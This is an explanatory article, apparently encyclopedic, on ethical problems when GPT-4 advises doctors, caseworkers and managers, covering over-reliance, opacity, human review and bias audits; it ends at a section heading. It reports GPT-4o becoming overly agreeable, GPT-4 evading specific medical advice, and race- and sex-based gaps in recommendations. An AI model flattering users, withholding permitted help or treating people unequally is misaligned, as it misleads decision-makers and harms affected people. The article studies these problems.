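# Ethical Problems Reported When GPT-4 Supports Human Decisions

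## What GPT-4 was and how it came to advise on decisions

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, and most people encountered it through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, where subscribers could ask it about anything. Some asked about decisions they had to make about other people. Doctors asked about diagnoses, managers about staff, caseworkers about families, and judges about points of law. The person who asked (the decision-maker) remained formally responsible for what happened to the patient, employee, child or litigant (the affected person).

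Most of the ethical problems that these professionals and the researchers studying them have reported are of three kinds: decision-makers accept wrong advice, nobody can check what a recommendation is based on, and people with similar cases may get different recommendations because of their race, sex or some other trait. All three are rooted in how the model generates an answer.

### How the model produces a recommendation

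OpenAI built GPT-4 in two stages, outlined in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the first, the company trained the model on public and licensed text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The trained model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer ends. The software produces a recommendation to refuse someone's application the same way it produces any other text.

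GPT-4 picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can bring different answers. In an invented example, the model reads a description of a patient and gives "admit" a probability of 0.7 and "discharge" 0.3. Of every ten doctors who type the same words, about three will read "discharge", followed by a fluent paragraph in favour of it, because each later token continues the text so far. A setting called temperature, T, controls the role of chance. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the split stays at 0.7 to 0.3. At T = 0.5 it becomes roughly 0.84 to 0.16, and as T approaches zero the model picks the more likely token every time. A low temperature makes the answer repeatable, but not necessarily correct. ChatGPT gave one response per question, so a doctor who asked only once could not tell how likely the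 other answer had been.

In the second stage, OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs from best to worst. It trained another model to predict which answers the average rater would prefer, then used those predictions as the reward in another round of training. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It rewards answers that raters like, and raters tend to like true ones. Tuning improved GPT-4's score a good deal on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can separate facts from popular misconceptions. But on multiple-choice exam questions, the tuned and untuned versions did equally well on average.

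Tuning also made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. OpenAI checked this on part of a large multiple-choice test and found that the untuned GPT-4 was very well calibrated and that the tuned version, which people consulted, was significantly worse. ChatGPT's users did not see these probabilities, so they had to go by the wording of an answer, which could be confident even when the answer was wrong.

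The loop also produces fabrications, called hallucinations, which OpenAI divides into two kinds. A closed-domain fabrication adds something that is not in a document the user supplied, such as an invented missed appointment in a summary of a case file. An open-domain fabrication is a false statement about the world, such as a court ruling that never happened. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at avoiding closed-domain fabrications and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones, but it still made many errors.

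GPT-4's exam results help explain why professionals were still interested in it. It passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth. On a self-assessment programme for medical knowledge, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 53%. Exams of this kind pose complete questions with known answers, which a caseworker's file seldom provides.

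### Versions, dates and withdrawals

"GPT-4" names a family of models, and it matters which one a study used. The first version reached paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023, while free accounts stayed on an older model, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A study from that year that mentions only "ChatGPT" may therefore have used a weaker model. GPT-4 Turbo followed on 6 November 2023, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI DevDay* (2023). It accepted the equivalent of more than 300 pages at once, OpenAI said at the launch, which made it possible to submit whole case files. OpenAI released Turbo in ChatGPT as well as to software developers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo, assistants, and new API features*, so "GPT-4 in ChatGPT" can mean either version from then on. GPT-4o came out on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that it matched Turbo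 on English text and did much better in other languages.

OpenAI has since withdrawn nearly all of them. It did so separately in ChatGPT and in the programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends text to a model and receives the answer. The API dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later list it issued in November 2026.

| Version | Left ChatGPT | Leaves the programming interface | Replacement OpenAI named |
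|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30 April 2025 | Original version 26 March 2026; later version scheduled for 23 October 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT; GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol, in the interface |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No separate date | Previews 26 March 2026; final version scheduled for 23 October 2026 | GPT-5 or GPT-4.1, then GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | First version scheduled for 23 October 2026; last two versions 14 January 2027 | GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT; GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Luna, in the interface |

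The November list of pending shutdowns no longer includes the models scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. Two versions of GPT-4o remain available to developers until January.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, restored it to paying users within days after complaints, and removed it for good in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then. Business customers kept it until 3 April 2026 inside custom GPTs, the tailored assistants that organisations build on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 in October 2026.

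A model's behaviour could also change while its name stayed the same. On 29 April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because the model's replies had become overly agreeable. This fault is especially serious when someone asks whether a decision they already favour is sound. If a study of "GPT-4o" does not say when it was run, readers cannot tell whether it used the faulty version.

### What OpenAI warned about in 2023

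OpenAI published GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the tests the company ran before release. In the section on over-reliance, OpenAI reasons roughly that users find the model right on matters they know, then trust it on matters they cannot judge. The remaining errors are fewer but harder to notice, because they come in an authoritative tone and are surrounded by accurate detail. Users then check less, and over time may lose the skill to check at all. OpenAI concluded that the problem probably grows as models improve, and that fabrications can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful.

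OpenAI was not reassured by the hedges that GPT-4 often included in its answers. Some of its early studies suggested that a cautious manner itself increases users' trust, and it expected users to pay less attention to the hedges over time. The hedges also did not reliably mark the answers that were wrong.

All of this was a forecast. The section gives no figures from those early studies, and OpenAI had not observed professionals using the released model. Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't show whether better models do more harm or less. If a model is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and users catch half the errors, ten get through. If a better model is wrong in 5 cases but users catch one error in ten, four or five get through. Users of the better model accept 90% of its wrong answers instead of 50%, but the total harm is roughly halved. Whether GPT-4's successors do more harm or less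 can only be determined by measuring both their error rates and how often users catch the errors.

OpenAI acknowledged that its testers had concentrated on demeaning or stereotyped text and had paid less attention to how the model might affect the allocation of jobs, benefits or other goods, a use that OpenAI said needed careful evaluation across groups. Its usage policies at the time prohibited using the model for high-risk government decision-making, such as in criminal justice and asylum, and for offering legal or health advice. It is unclear from the wording how far this applied to a doctor who asks for a second opinion and then decides alone. The same document describes training the model to respond appropriately to medical and legal questions, so OpenAI evidently expected people to ask them.

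### Three ways into a decision

In open consultation, the decision-maker types a question into a chat window. For example, a doctor might list a patient's symptoms and ask what could explain them. Because the doctor chooses when to ask and what to mention, the doctor's assumptions can influence the consultation. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 could accept obviously false statements from a user.

For automatic checks, an organisation builds the model into its software, and the output appears during people's work without anyone asking a question. In Kenyan clinics, for example, a tool called AI Consult reviews the clinician's entries and raises an alert over a possible mistake. Such checks are becoming easier to build. In October 2026 OpenAI released a "Decisions API", which its *Changelog* describes as turning text and images into typed answers, meaning ones in a fixed format that other software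 can act on. One request can carry up to 400 questions.

Drafting and summarizing can influence a decision even though they look like clerical help, because the person deciding relies on the model's text. A child protection worker in Australia, for example, used ChatGPT in writing a report for a court. The model may not recommend anything in such cases, but anyone who hasn't read the file can't see what a summary leaves out.

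### Over-reliance, opacity and unequal treatment

Advice can be right or wrong, and the decision-maker can follow it or not.

| | Decision-maker follows it | Decision-maker does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Justified reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, is one cause of over-reliance; haste and inexperience can be others. Many studies report adherence, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the model's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. In 100 yes-or-no cases where the model is right 80 times, a caseworker who always follows it has an adherence of 100%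 and makes 20 errors, all from over-reliance. A colleague who follows 70 of the right recommendations and 6 of the wrong ones has an adherence of 76% and makes 16 errors, ten of them from under-reliance. The colleague makes four fewer errors, but a manager could not work out that difference from adherence or the over-reliance count alone.

Opacity means that neither the decision-maker nor the person affected can find out what produced a recommendation. The reasons are partly commercial, since OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, how it was trained or how its training data was constructed. They are also technical, because a model asked for its reasons generates more text by the same loop, and that text may be a sensible argument for the recommendation without being what led to it. GPT-4's withdrawal also means that someone who contests a 2024 decision after January 2027 will be unable to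 put the case to the same model through OpenAI's standard service. Newer models are not necessarily more transparent. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, neither lets developers set the temperature nor reports token probabilities.

Unequal treatment means that people get different recommendations from the model, or different decisions based on them, when their cases differ only in a trait that should not matter, such as race or sex.

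A common reply to all three worries is that the model only advises and a human decides. Organisations apply this by requiring a person to review the output before it takes effect. This helps, because a reviewer with expertise and time can catch errors, and the affected person has somebody to hold to account. But over-reliance by definition happens when a human decides, so having a human decide cannot cure it. The reviewer's approval also doesn't show what produced the advice, and a reviewer who adopts the model's stated reasons may pass them on as their own. Reviewers can miss unequal treatment because they see one applicant at a time. Each recommendation may look defensible on its own, and the pattern emerges only when someone compares many cases.

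Several kinds of evidence bear on these problems. Ethical arguments concern what would be wrong with model-assisted decisions even if the advice were good. Tests of the model alone can show whether its answers differ by group, especially counterfactual audits, which resubmit a case with only one trait changed. Controlled experiments, mostly on vignettes (written or filmed cases), measure whether people catch wrong advice. Trials in working organisations measure whether real patients or clients fare better or worse. Official investigations reconstruct how a particular decision went wrong, but do not show how often such errors happen. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners say they do and what worries them.

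## What ethicists argued about model-assisted decisions

Philosophers and legal scholars developed the main ethical arguments about GPT-4's advice before GPT-4 existed. They were writing about predictive algorithms, which score such things as a defendant's risk of reoffending or an applicant's chance of repaying a loan. GPT-4 writes prose instead of a score and gives reasons when asked, and no designer chose which facts it should weigh. The arguments about reasons, blame and human review still apply to it, though not always with the same force.

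### The right to reasons

The argument from opacity runs like this:

1. Someone whose life a decision seriously affects has a right to know the reasons for it.
2. If the decision-maker relied on GPT-4, nobody can recover what produced the recommendation.
3. So relying on GPT-4 wrongs the affected person, even when the decision is a good one.

The first premise matters in practice because a person who doesn't know why an agency refused a benefit doesn't know what to dispute on appeal. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) treats opacity as a matter of power, because the affected person often can't learn how the system arrived at its output, and notes that opacity also makes bias worse. The basis for the second premise is that the reasons GPT-4 gives for a recommendation may not be what led to it.

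Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reply that people don't meet this standard either. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search the precedents until something supports it. Appeal courts are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's view of which witness to believe, so the step that decided a case may get almost no review. People do give reasons, but they often misjudge their own motives and make up the reasons afterwards.

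Zerilli and colleagues accept the first premise and favour a legal right to explanation, but they disagree about what counts as an explanation. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, it is enough to know that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without knowing what her neurons did. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour, by beliefs and desires instead of by mechanism, the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues want something similar from machines, such as a statement of which factors counted most or what would have changed the outcome. In one example they reproduce, a car insurer tells a driver that doing 10% or less of their driving at night would have earned the cheapest rate.

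GPT-4 can write a sentence like the insurer's about any decision, whether or not it is true. The insurer's sentence is true only if its software really would have offered the cheaper rate had the fact it cites been different. To test a similar sentence from GPT-4, someone has to resubmit the case with that one fact changed, and do it many times, because the answers vary by chance. A doctor who just asks the model to explain itself has not done this. So even under the lower standard that the double-standard reply sets for GPT-4, a fluent paragraph of reasons is not enough.

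The argument also weakens when decision-makers have their own reasons. A doctor can tell the patient the reasons for a diagnosis if the doctor reached it independently and used GPT-4 only as a check, but not if the doctor adopted the model's answer.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that machines may be as transparent as people but still wants more transparency from them. Hill argues that people can tolerate each other's hidden reasoning because it is fairly stable, similar from person to person, and reasonably safe. Human prejudice, for instance, is at least familiar. An opaque machine could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, partly because it can produce plausible reasons for its decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a stricter standard for algorithms in some situations.

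Zerilli and colleagues argue that the standard a decision must meet should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. They see an algorithm's wide reach as no special reason to be stricter with it, since a supreme court's rulings also bind millions. But they allow that a higher standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

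The disagreement with Hill is partly about an empirical question, whether a model's hidden errors resemble human ones closely enough for ordinary safeguards to catch them. Hill has a point about stability for GPT-4 in particular, because OpenAI changed the model's behaviour without changing its name, while colleagues' ways of thinking seldom change so suddenly.

Some ethicists ask for consent as well as reasons. Armitage (2024), in *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, argues that doctors must tell patients if a language model will influence their care and must let them refuse it and still be treated. This would be workable for a doctor who types questions into a chat window, but much harder in a hospital where the model checks every record automatically.

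### Blame without control

Suppose a caseworker approves a summary that GPT-4 wrote, and the summary leaves out a violent incident. The caseworker's name is on the file.

1. Blaming someone for an error is fair only if that person had a real chance to prevent it.
2. People who sign off on GPT-4's output often lack the time, information or training to check it.
3. Organisations blame them anyway, because they signed.
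4. So the blame falls on people who had no real control.

Green (2021), a policy scholar who studies government algorithms, writes that rules requiring human oversight can shift blame onto frontline staff, while the tool's vendor and the agency that bought it avoid accountability. Lack of time is a large part of the problem. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green, commenting on Google's spam protection for Gmail, said the human overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

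The usual reply is that professionals already answer for tools and subordinates they don't fully control. A senior doctor, for example, answers for a junior's work without watching every examination. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) make a version of this argument, mainly about the military. They argue that a machine can take over a task but not the responsibility for it, which "may be redistributed, but it is never eliminated". Commanders are supposed to know their subordinates' strengths and to take a decision away from anyone unfit to make it.

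The comparison holds better in some workplaces than in others. The senior doctor can question the junior, has seen the junior's earlier work and can decide which tasks to delegate. Wood and Rebera think an operator can similarly learn to recognize when an opaque system is near its limits, much as a handler does with an animal. A doctor who has used GPT-4 for a year may have some of this knowledge, though an update to the model could make it out of date. A caseworker has very little of it if the agency installed the model last month and allows ten minutes per file.

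Somebody is always responsible, as Wood and Rebera insist, but the reply also implies that it need not be only the person who signed. If superiors answer for what they delegate and to whom, then the manager who set the ten-minute limit shares the blame for the missing incident.

### Human review as a safeguard

Green's main target is the assumption that human review makes a risky system acceptable. Applied to GPT-4, the argument is:

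1. Policies allow organisations to use a risky model on condition that a person reviews its output.
2. The condition protects affected people only if reviewers can catch the model's errors.
3. The evidence suggests that reviewers cannot do this reliably.
4. So the condition lets risky models into use without providing the protection that justified it.

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are unable to provide the oversight required. As a result, the policies legitimize faulty tools and create a false sense of security. The evidence came from predictive algorithms and may not fully apply to GPT-4, because its prose gives a reviewer more to check than a score does, but also more to be persuaded by. Experiments that deliberately give professionals wrong advice can show which effect is larger.

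Green is asking whether the agency should have adopted the tool, and the reply that an imperfect check is better than none only applies once the tool is in use. In a hypothetical agency, caseworkers on their own get 12 decisions in 100 wrong, and a model's recommendations are wrong in 20. If reviewers add no errors of their own, the tool helps when they catch half of the model's errors, leaving 10, but makes decisions worse when they catch only a quarter, leaving 15. The case for adoption therefore depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which an agency can't know until somebody measures it.

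Another reply is that organisations could make review better, and Green concedes that oversight may improve. An example from Wood and Rebera suggests what good review needs. A security system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a guard checks the footage, sees no weapon and takes no action. The guard catches the error because the footage is evidence independent of the system and the mistake is obvious. A supervisor who reads GPT-4's summary of a case file, without the file, has neither advantage. The guard's example makes Green's third premise too broad as a claim about all review, though the premise looks right for much of the review that agencies arrange.

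Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

### Not using the model as the default

Wood and Rebera also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use an opaque system. Other things being equal, they argue, people should act themselves or use a deterministic system (one that gives the same output for the same input) unless the opaque system clearly improves outcomes, streamlines processes or reduces the inputs needed for a given result. They count large language models as opaque systems, so the rule covers GPT-4 and its successors.

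Taken literally, the rule excludes very little. A tool needs to meet only one of the three exceptions, and nearly any tool that drafts or summarises saves somebody time. An agency could satisfy the rule with a summariser that halves reading time but makes decisions slightly worse. Requiring better outcomes, or at least no worse ones, would make the rule much stricter.

In their fuller, stricter account, they treat judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. A commander should hand tasks to an opaque system only if she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the critical decisions, and only if no deterministic system or colleague can take them on. Someone who delegates and ends the day with plenty of judgment left has delegated too much. The test is also meant to preserve skills, because people rarely keep practising what they delegate.

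By this test, a doctor turns to GPT-4 when exhausted, which is also when the doctor is least able to notice that its advice is wrong. Wood and Rebera doubt that general rules could solve this problem. They rely instead on self-knowledge and good character, and on superiors who step in when those are missing. Green's proposal doesn't depend on tired people judging their own tiredness, and it can draw on the pattern of errors across thousands of cases, which no individual user sees. But it was designed for government agencies and would do little about a doctor who opens ChatGPT on a phone.

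### What the literature rests on

*The ethics of ChatGPT in medicine and healthcare* (Haltaufderheide and Ranisch, 2024) reviewed the literature in medicine, where much of this writing appeared. The search produced 796 records, of which 53 were kept. Only 23 of these were original articles, including theoretical ones, while eleven were letters and six were editorials. Most concerned ChatGPT, and only ten named GPT-4 among the systems they discussed, so much of the apparent literature on GPT-4 may be about weaker models or no particular model.

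The review sorts the proposed uses into four fields: clinical applications, support for patients, support for health professionals, and public health. The main concerns across these fields are fairness and bias, harm to patients, transparency, and privacy. The review also identifies a concern distinctive of language models, their tendency to produce convincing but inaccurate content. In diagnosis, some of the reviewed papers warn that an opaque model could leave doctors unable to justify their conclusions to patients. One of these papers also warns that a model could supply doctors with false justifications.

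Haltaufderheide and Ranisch acknowledge that this discussion is speculative. On communication with patients, they could not tell from the papers where, when or how anyone would use the models. On diagnosis, they note that unaided doctors also make mistakes, so the ethical question is whether a model does better or worse than the existing alternative, which the papers didn't address. They also question whether the current experimental use of these models is necessary and justified. Nearly everyone in the literature calls for human oversight, but Haltaufderheide and Ranisch want the debate to move on to what oversight would be acceptable in each setting, given the possible harm and how much error is tolerable.

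A later review, *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, suggests that the concerns have changed little. Bias and fairness is the most common topic, with seven of the 27 papers covered, while safety, transparency and accountability have four each. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, not which problems patients meet most often.

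Outside medicine, papers whose titles suggest a study of GPT-4 in decision-making often contain no data from anyone who used it. *Addressing Ethical Challenges in the Use of GPT-4 for Decision-Making Systems* (Saany, Liban and colleagues, 2025) is a fair example. It presents three "real-world case studies", in which a hospital uses GPT-4 to diagnose patients, an investment firm uses it to trade and law enforcement agencies use it to predict crime. It names none of these organisations, gives no dates and reports no outcomes. Its findings section describes what the research is "anticipated" to contribute. It also states that GPT-4 "would likely" build on the architecture of earlier models, although GPT-4 had been out for more than two years.

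The paper also ranks GPT-4 last on transparency, behind GPT-3, an older language model called BERT and ordinary statistical methods, because of its "trillions of parameters". OpenAI never disclosed the number of parameters, and no measurements support the ranking. Some of the paper's hypotheses are reasonable. For instance, training on human ratings may build the raters' cultural assumptions into the advice, which a researcher could test by comparing groups of raters. Papers like this are useful as lists of problems to look for, but they are not evidence that any of those problems occurred.

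### Tests of the model's own ethical judgment

Some researchers examined the ethical quality of the advice itself rather than how people use it. In *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios* (2025), researchers at Sichuan University gave GPT-4 Turbo ethical dilemmas from ten areas of medicine, including euthanasia, organ transplantation and surrogacy, with four or five cases in each. When they asked directly, nearly half of the attempts failed, typically because the model avoided specific advice and told the user to consult a doctor. They then refined the prompt until it reliably produced a recommendation. The results therefore describe GPT-4 after prompting had removed its usual caution, and most doctors would not have used it that way.

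Two raters scored the answers out of 5 for relevance (4.73 on average), succinctness (4.89), practicability (4.19) and clarity (4.16), with an overall average of 4.49. These ratings don't measure whether the advice is ethical, so an answer could score well on all four while recommending something indefensible.

In a separate ethical check, the raters asked two questions about each of four standard principles of medical ethics. An answer was consistent with a principle if it passed both.

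| Principle | Answers consistent with it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy (respecting the patient's choices) | 89% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 82% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 87% |
| Justice (treating people fairly) | 86% |

The headline figure of 86% matches the average of these four rates. It can't be the share of answers that satisfied every principle, because that share could be no higher than the lowest rate, 82%. Consistency fell to 60% on organ transplantation and on public resources, which both involve deciding who gets something scarce. But each area had so few cases that 60% may mean three out of five, and the differences between areas were not statistically significant. The raters found 13 errors in all and classed seven as ethical misalignment. Passing the check also doesn't make a recommendation right, since two doctors can respect all four principles and still disagree about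 who should get the organ.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreement over kidney allocation by giving GPT-4o and eight other models choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants, and each model answered the 14 choices 60 times. People went against the majority choice in about 17% of their responses, compared with 3% for GPT-4o and 6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose answers varied most in the comparison.

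Part of that gap is unsurprising, because the human figure pools many people who disagree with one another, while 60 runs of a single model are more like asking one person 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues answer that organisations which deploy a model also consult one system repeatedly. When they added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every scenario and the models hardly ever did. This result is harder to attribute to pooling, because a single person can also be undecided. Other wordings of the option, such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

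The models agreed with people when one patient had the stronger claim on every count. In cases that divided people, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and less to how long a patient had waited. Further training helped somewhat. The researchers trained four smaller open models (not GPT-4o) on 3,960 human choices, and the best of them then predicted 66% of people's answers when a coin flip was allowed, up from 45%. But the trained models chose coin flips in the wrong cases, and missed more than three quarters of the cases in which people had chosen one.

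These two-patient puzzles leave out the medical compatibility and formal rules involved in real kidney allocation, and the human answers came mostly from Western, educated populations. Newer models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed the same lack of indecision as GPT-4o, though the study includes no model released in 2026. The practical risk for a doctor who consults such a model is mistaking a close call for a clear one.

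The results also complicate Hill's claim that human reasoning is more uniform. Each model was more uniform than the people were, but the models differed from one another. In one experiment, the two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always preferred the lighter drinker. If hospitals relied on such advice, a patient's chances could depend on which model the hospital had bought.

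## Tests for unequal treatment by race, sex and other traits

The choice of model could change which patient gets a kidney, and so could race or sex if a model advises differently on patients who are otherwise the same. Researchers have tested GPT-4 and later models for such differences in emergency medicine, pain treatment, pay offers and second-hand sales. Some found large gaps, some found none, and a few found gaps in favour of the groups that usually fare worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in test design.

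### How a counterfactual audit works

The researcher takes a written case and a question with a countable answer, such as whether to admit the patient, and makes two or more versions that differ in a single trait. The cue can be a label ("a 45-year-old Black woman") or something less direct, such as a name. The researcher then submits each version many times and counts the answers. The measured gap is the difference between two rates:

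gap = (share of answers recommending X for version A) − (share of answers recommending X for version B)

In an invented example, GPT-4 recommends admission in 140 of 200 runs (70%) when the patient is a man and in 116 of 200 (58%) when the patient is a woman, a gap of 12 percentage points.

Running each version once would be nearly useless, because the model's output is partly random. Suppose the model treats men and women exactly alike and recommends admission 70% of the time for both. The answers for a man and a woman would still differ in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Auditors call this rate of disagreement between identical prompts the noise floor.

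More runs reduce the role of chance. The standard error of a gap, roughly how far chance alone tends to shift it, is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n], where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of runs per version. With both rates at 70%, it is about 13 points for 25 runs and under 5 points for 200. Chance could therefore easily produce a 12-point gap in 25 runs but would be unlikely to do so in 200.

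Running the same case many times only shows how the model handles one particular patient with a sore throat, so researchers need a varied set of cases to learn how it handles patients in general. Researchers who compare many groups on many questions also need to correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five in every 100 comparisons will look significant even if no real differences exist.

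### Emergency rooms and clinics

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 19 teaching cases, chosen so that neither race nor sex should change the likely diagnoses. They described each patient as a man or a woman and as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, and repeated each prompt 25 times. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging (CT, MRI or abdominal ultrasound) for 34% of Black patients and 43% of White patients. Differences in referrals to specialists were smaller and not statistically significant.

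Race or sex also changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of the 19 cases. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked this diagnosis first for every White patient, but in only 42 of 50 answers about Black men and 32 of 50 each about Hispanic and Asian men. In the other answers, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked panic and anxiety about one place higher for women than for men. This fits a familiar stereotype, but the clot had an average rank of 1.0, so the correct diagnosis still came first for both sexes.

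Zack and colleagues ran one heart case through GPT-4 200 times with a female patient and 200 times with a male patient. GPT-4 rated a stress test as highly important for 58% of the women and 71% of the men. With only 25 runs each, a gap of that size would have been about one standard error. The case came from an earlier study of human cardiologists, who showed no significant difference by sex on stress tests but favoured men for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. GPT-4 rated angiography as moderately important for everyone, with a slightly higher average score for men.

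The direction of the gaps also varied. GPT-4 rated statements about patients from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It gave a higher average rating to the statement that a White man was exaggerating his pain (3.84) than to the same statement about a Black woman (2.24). But it also gave a higher rating to the statement that a Black man was abusing an opioid painkiller (2.80) than to the same statement about a woman of any group (2.20 to 2.36). No group was treated worse in every case. The average gap over many cases could therefore be close to zero even though individual patients got worse advice.

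Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, on more traits. Another language model wrote 500 emergency cases, and two physicians reviewed 200 of them. Each case appeared once without a label and 23 times with one, such as a race, an income level, a sexual orientation or homelessness. The models answered four questions about every version: how urgent the case was, which tests to order, what treatment to give, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

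The mental health question produced by far the widest gaps. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for patients labeled homeless than for the same patients without a label, and 41% more likely for those labeled transgender men. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences in urgency, of about 3%, and these models rated Black, Native American or homeless patients as more urgent.

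The team later enlarged the study to 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds, with more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement by their employer, the New York hospital group Mount Sinai. TechTarget reported that half of the cases were real. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated.

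Not all of these gaps are obviously unfair. A mental health assessment may be a sensible offer to someone who has been sleeping on the street, and no audit can settle whether housing should affect the recommendation. It is much harder to see why being bisexual should affect it for a patient with abdominal pain. The income gap is even harder to defend, since a scan is no more informative for a rich patient. A higher urgency rating can help or harm a patient, because it can lead to faster care or needless intervention.

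### What to offer for a bicycle

GPT-4 often refused to answer, or answered evasively, when a prompt stated someone's race. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) therefore used names that Americans strongly associate with Black or White men or women. The study put 40 names into 42 prompts and ran each combination 100 times, mainly on a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which produced 168,000 answers. In one prompt, the user wants to buy a bicycle from the named person and asks what to offer first. The user decides what to offer, and the seller loses out if the offer is low.

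When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average of $74 for sellers with Black-sounding names and $154 for those with White-sounding names. The average was $226 for White men and $61 for Black women. The gap nearly disappeared when the prompt described the bicycle, and disappeared completely when it also gave the market value. The table shows the average answers for Black-sounding names first, then for White-sounding names. In the last column, the prompt also included a market value, a previous salary or the amount a candidate had raised.

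| Question | Little detail | With a description | With a description and a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer for a bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| First offer for a car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| First offer for a house | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| Starting salary, software developer | $75,828 / $74,488 | $69,580 / $69,550 | $109,963 / $109,943 |
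| Starting salary, lawyer | $81,662 / $81,135 | $67,228 / $69,338 | $129,462 / $129,122 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | 43% / 43% | 43% / 43% | 45% / 52% |

Salinas and colleagues conclude that adding a relevant number to the prompt usually removes the gap, while adding a description has inconsistent effects. Most of the table supports this. When the prompt described the house, a gap of nearly $27,000 appeared where there had been none. Some of GPT-4's answers to that prompt included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. The council race is an exception, because the gap appeared only after the prompt included the amount of money the candidate had raised.

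The differences were much smaller for salaries than for the bicycle. Differences by race were small and went in both directions. Security guards with Black-sounding names got offers about 1.5% higher than those with White-sounding names when the prompt gave their years of experience. Sex mattered more for lawyers. When the prompt included years of experience, GPT-4 suggested $70,900 for men and $65,665 for women, a gap of about 7%. Adding the previous salary to the prompt removed women's disadvantage, but an employer who relies on previous salaries can carry an earlier employer's discrimination into the new offer.

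A manager who types one line and a name leaves GPT-4 more room to fill in missing details from associations in its training text than a caseworker who uploads a complete file. Removing race from the prompt would not solve this, since the name alone may prompt the same associations. Salinas and colleagues note that, in American law, unequal results of this kind are closer to disparate impact (a practice that harms one group more without good justification) than to intentional discrimination.

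### Audits that found no gap, or the opposite one

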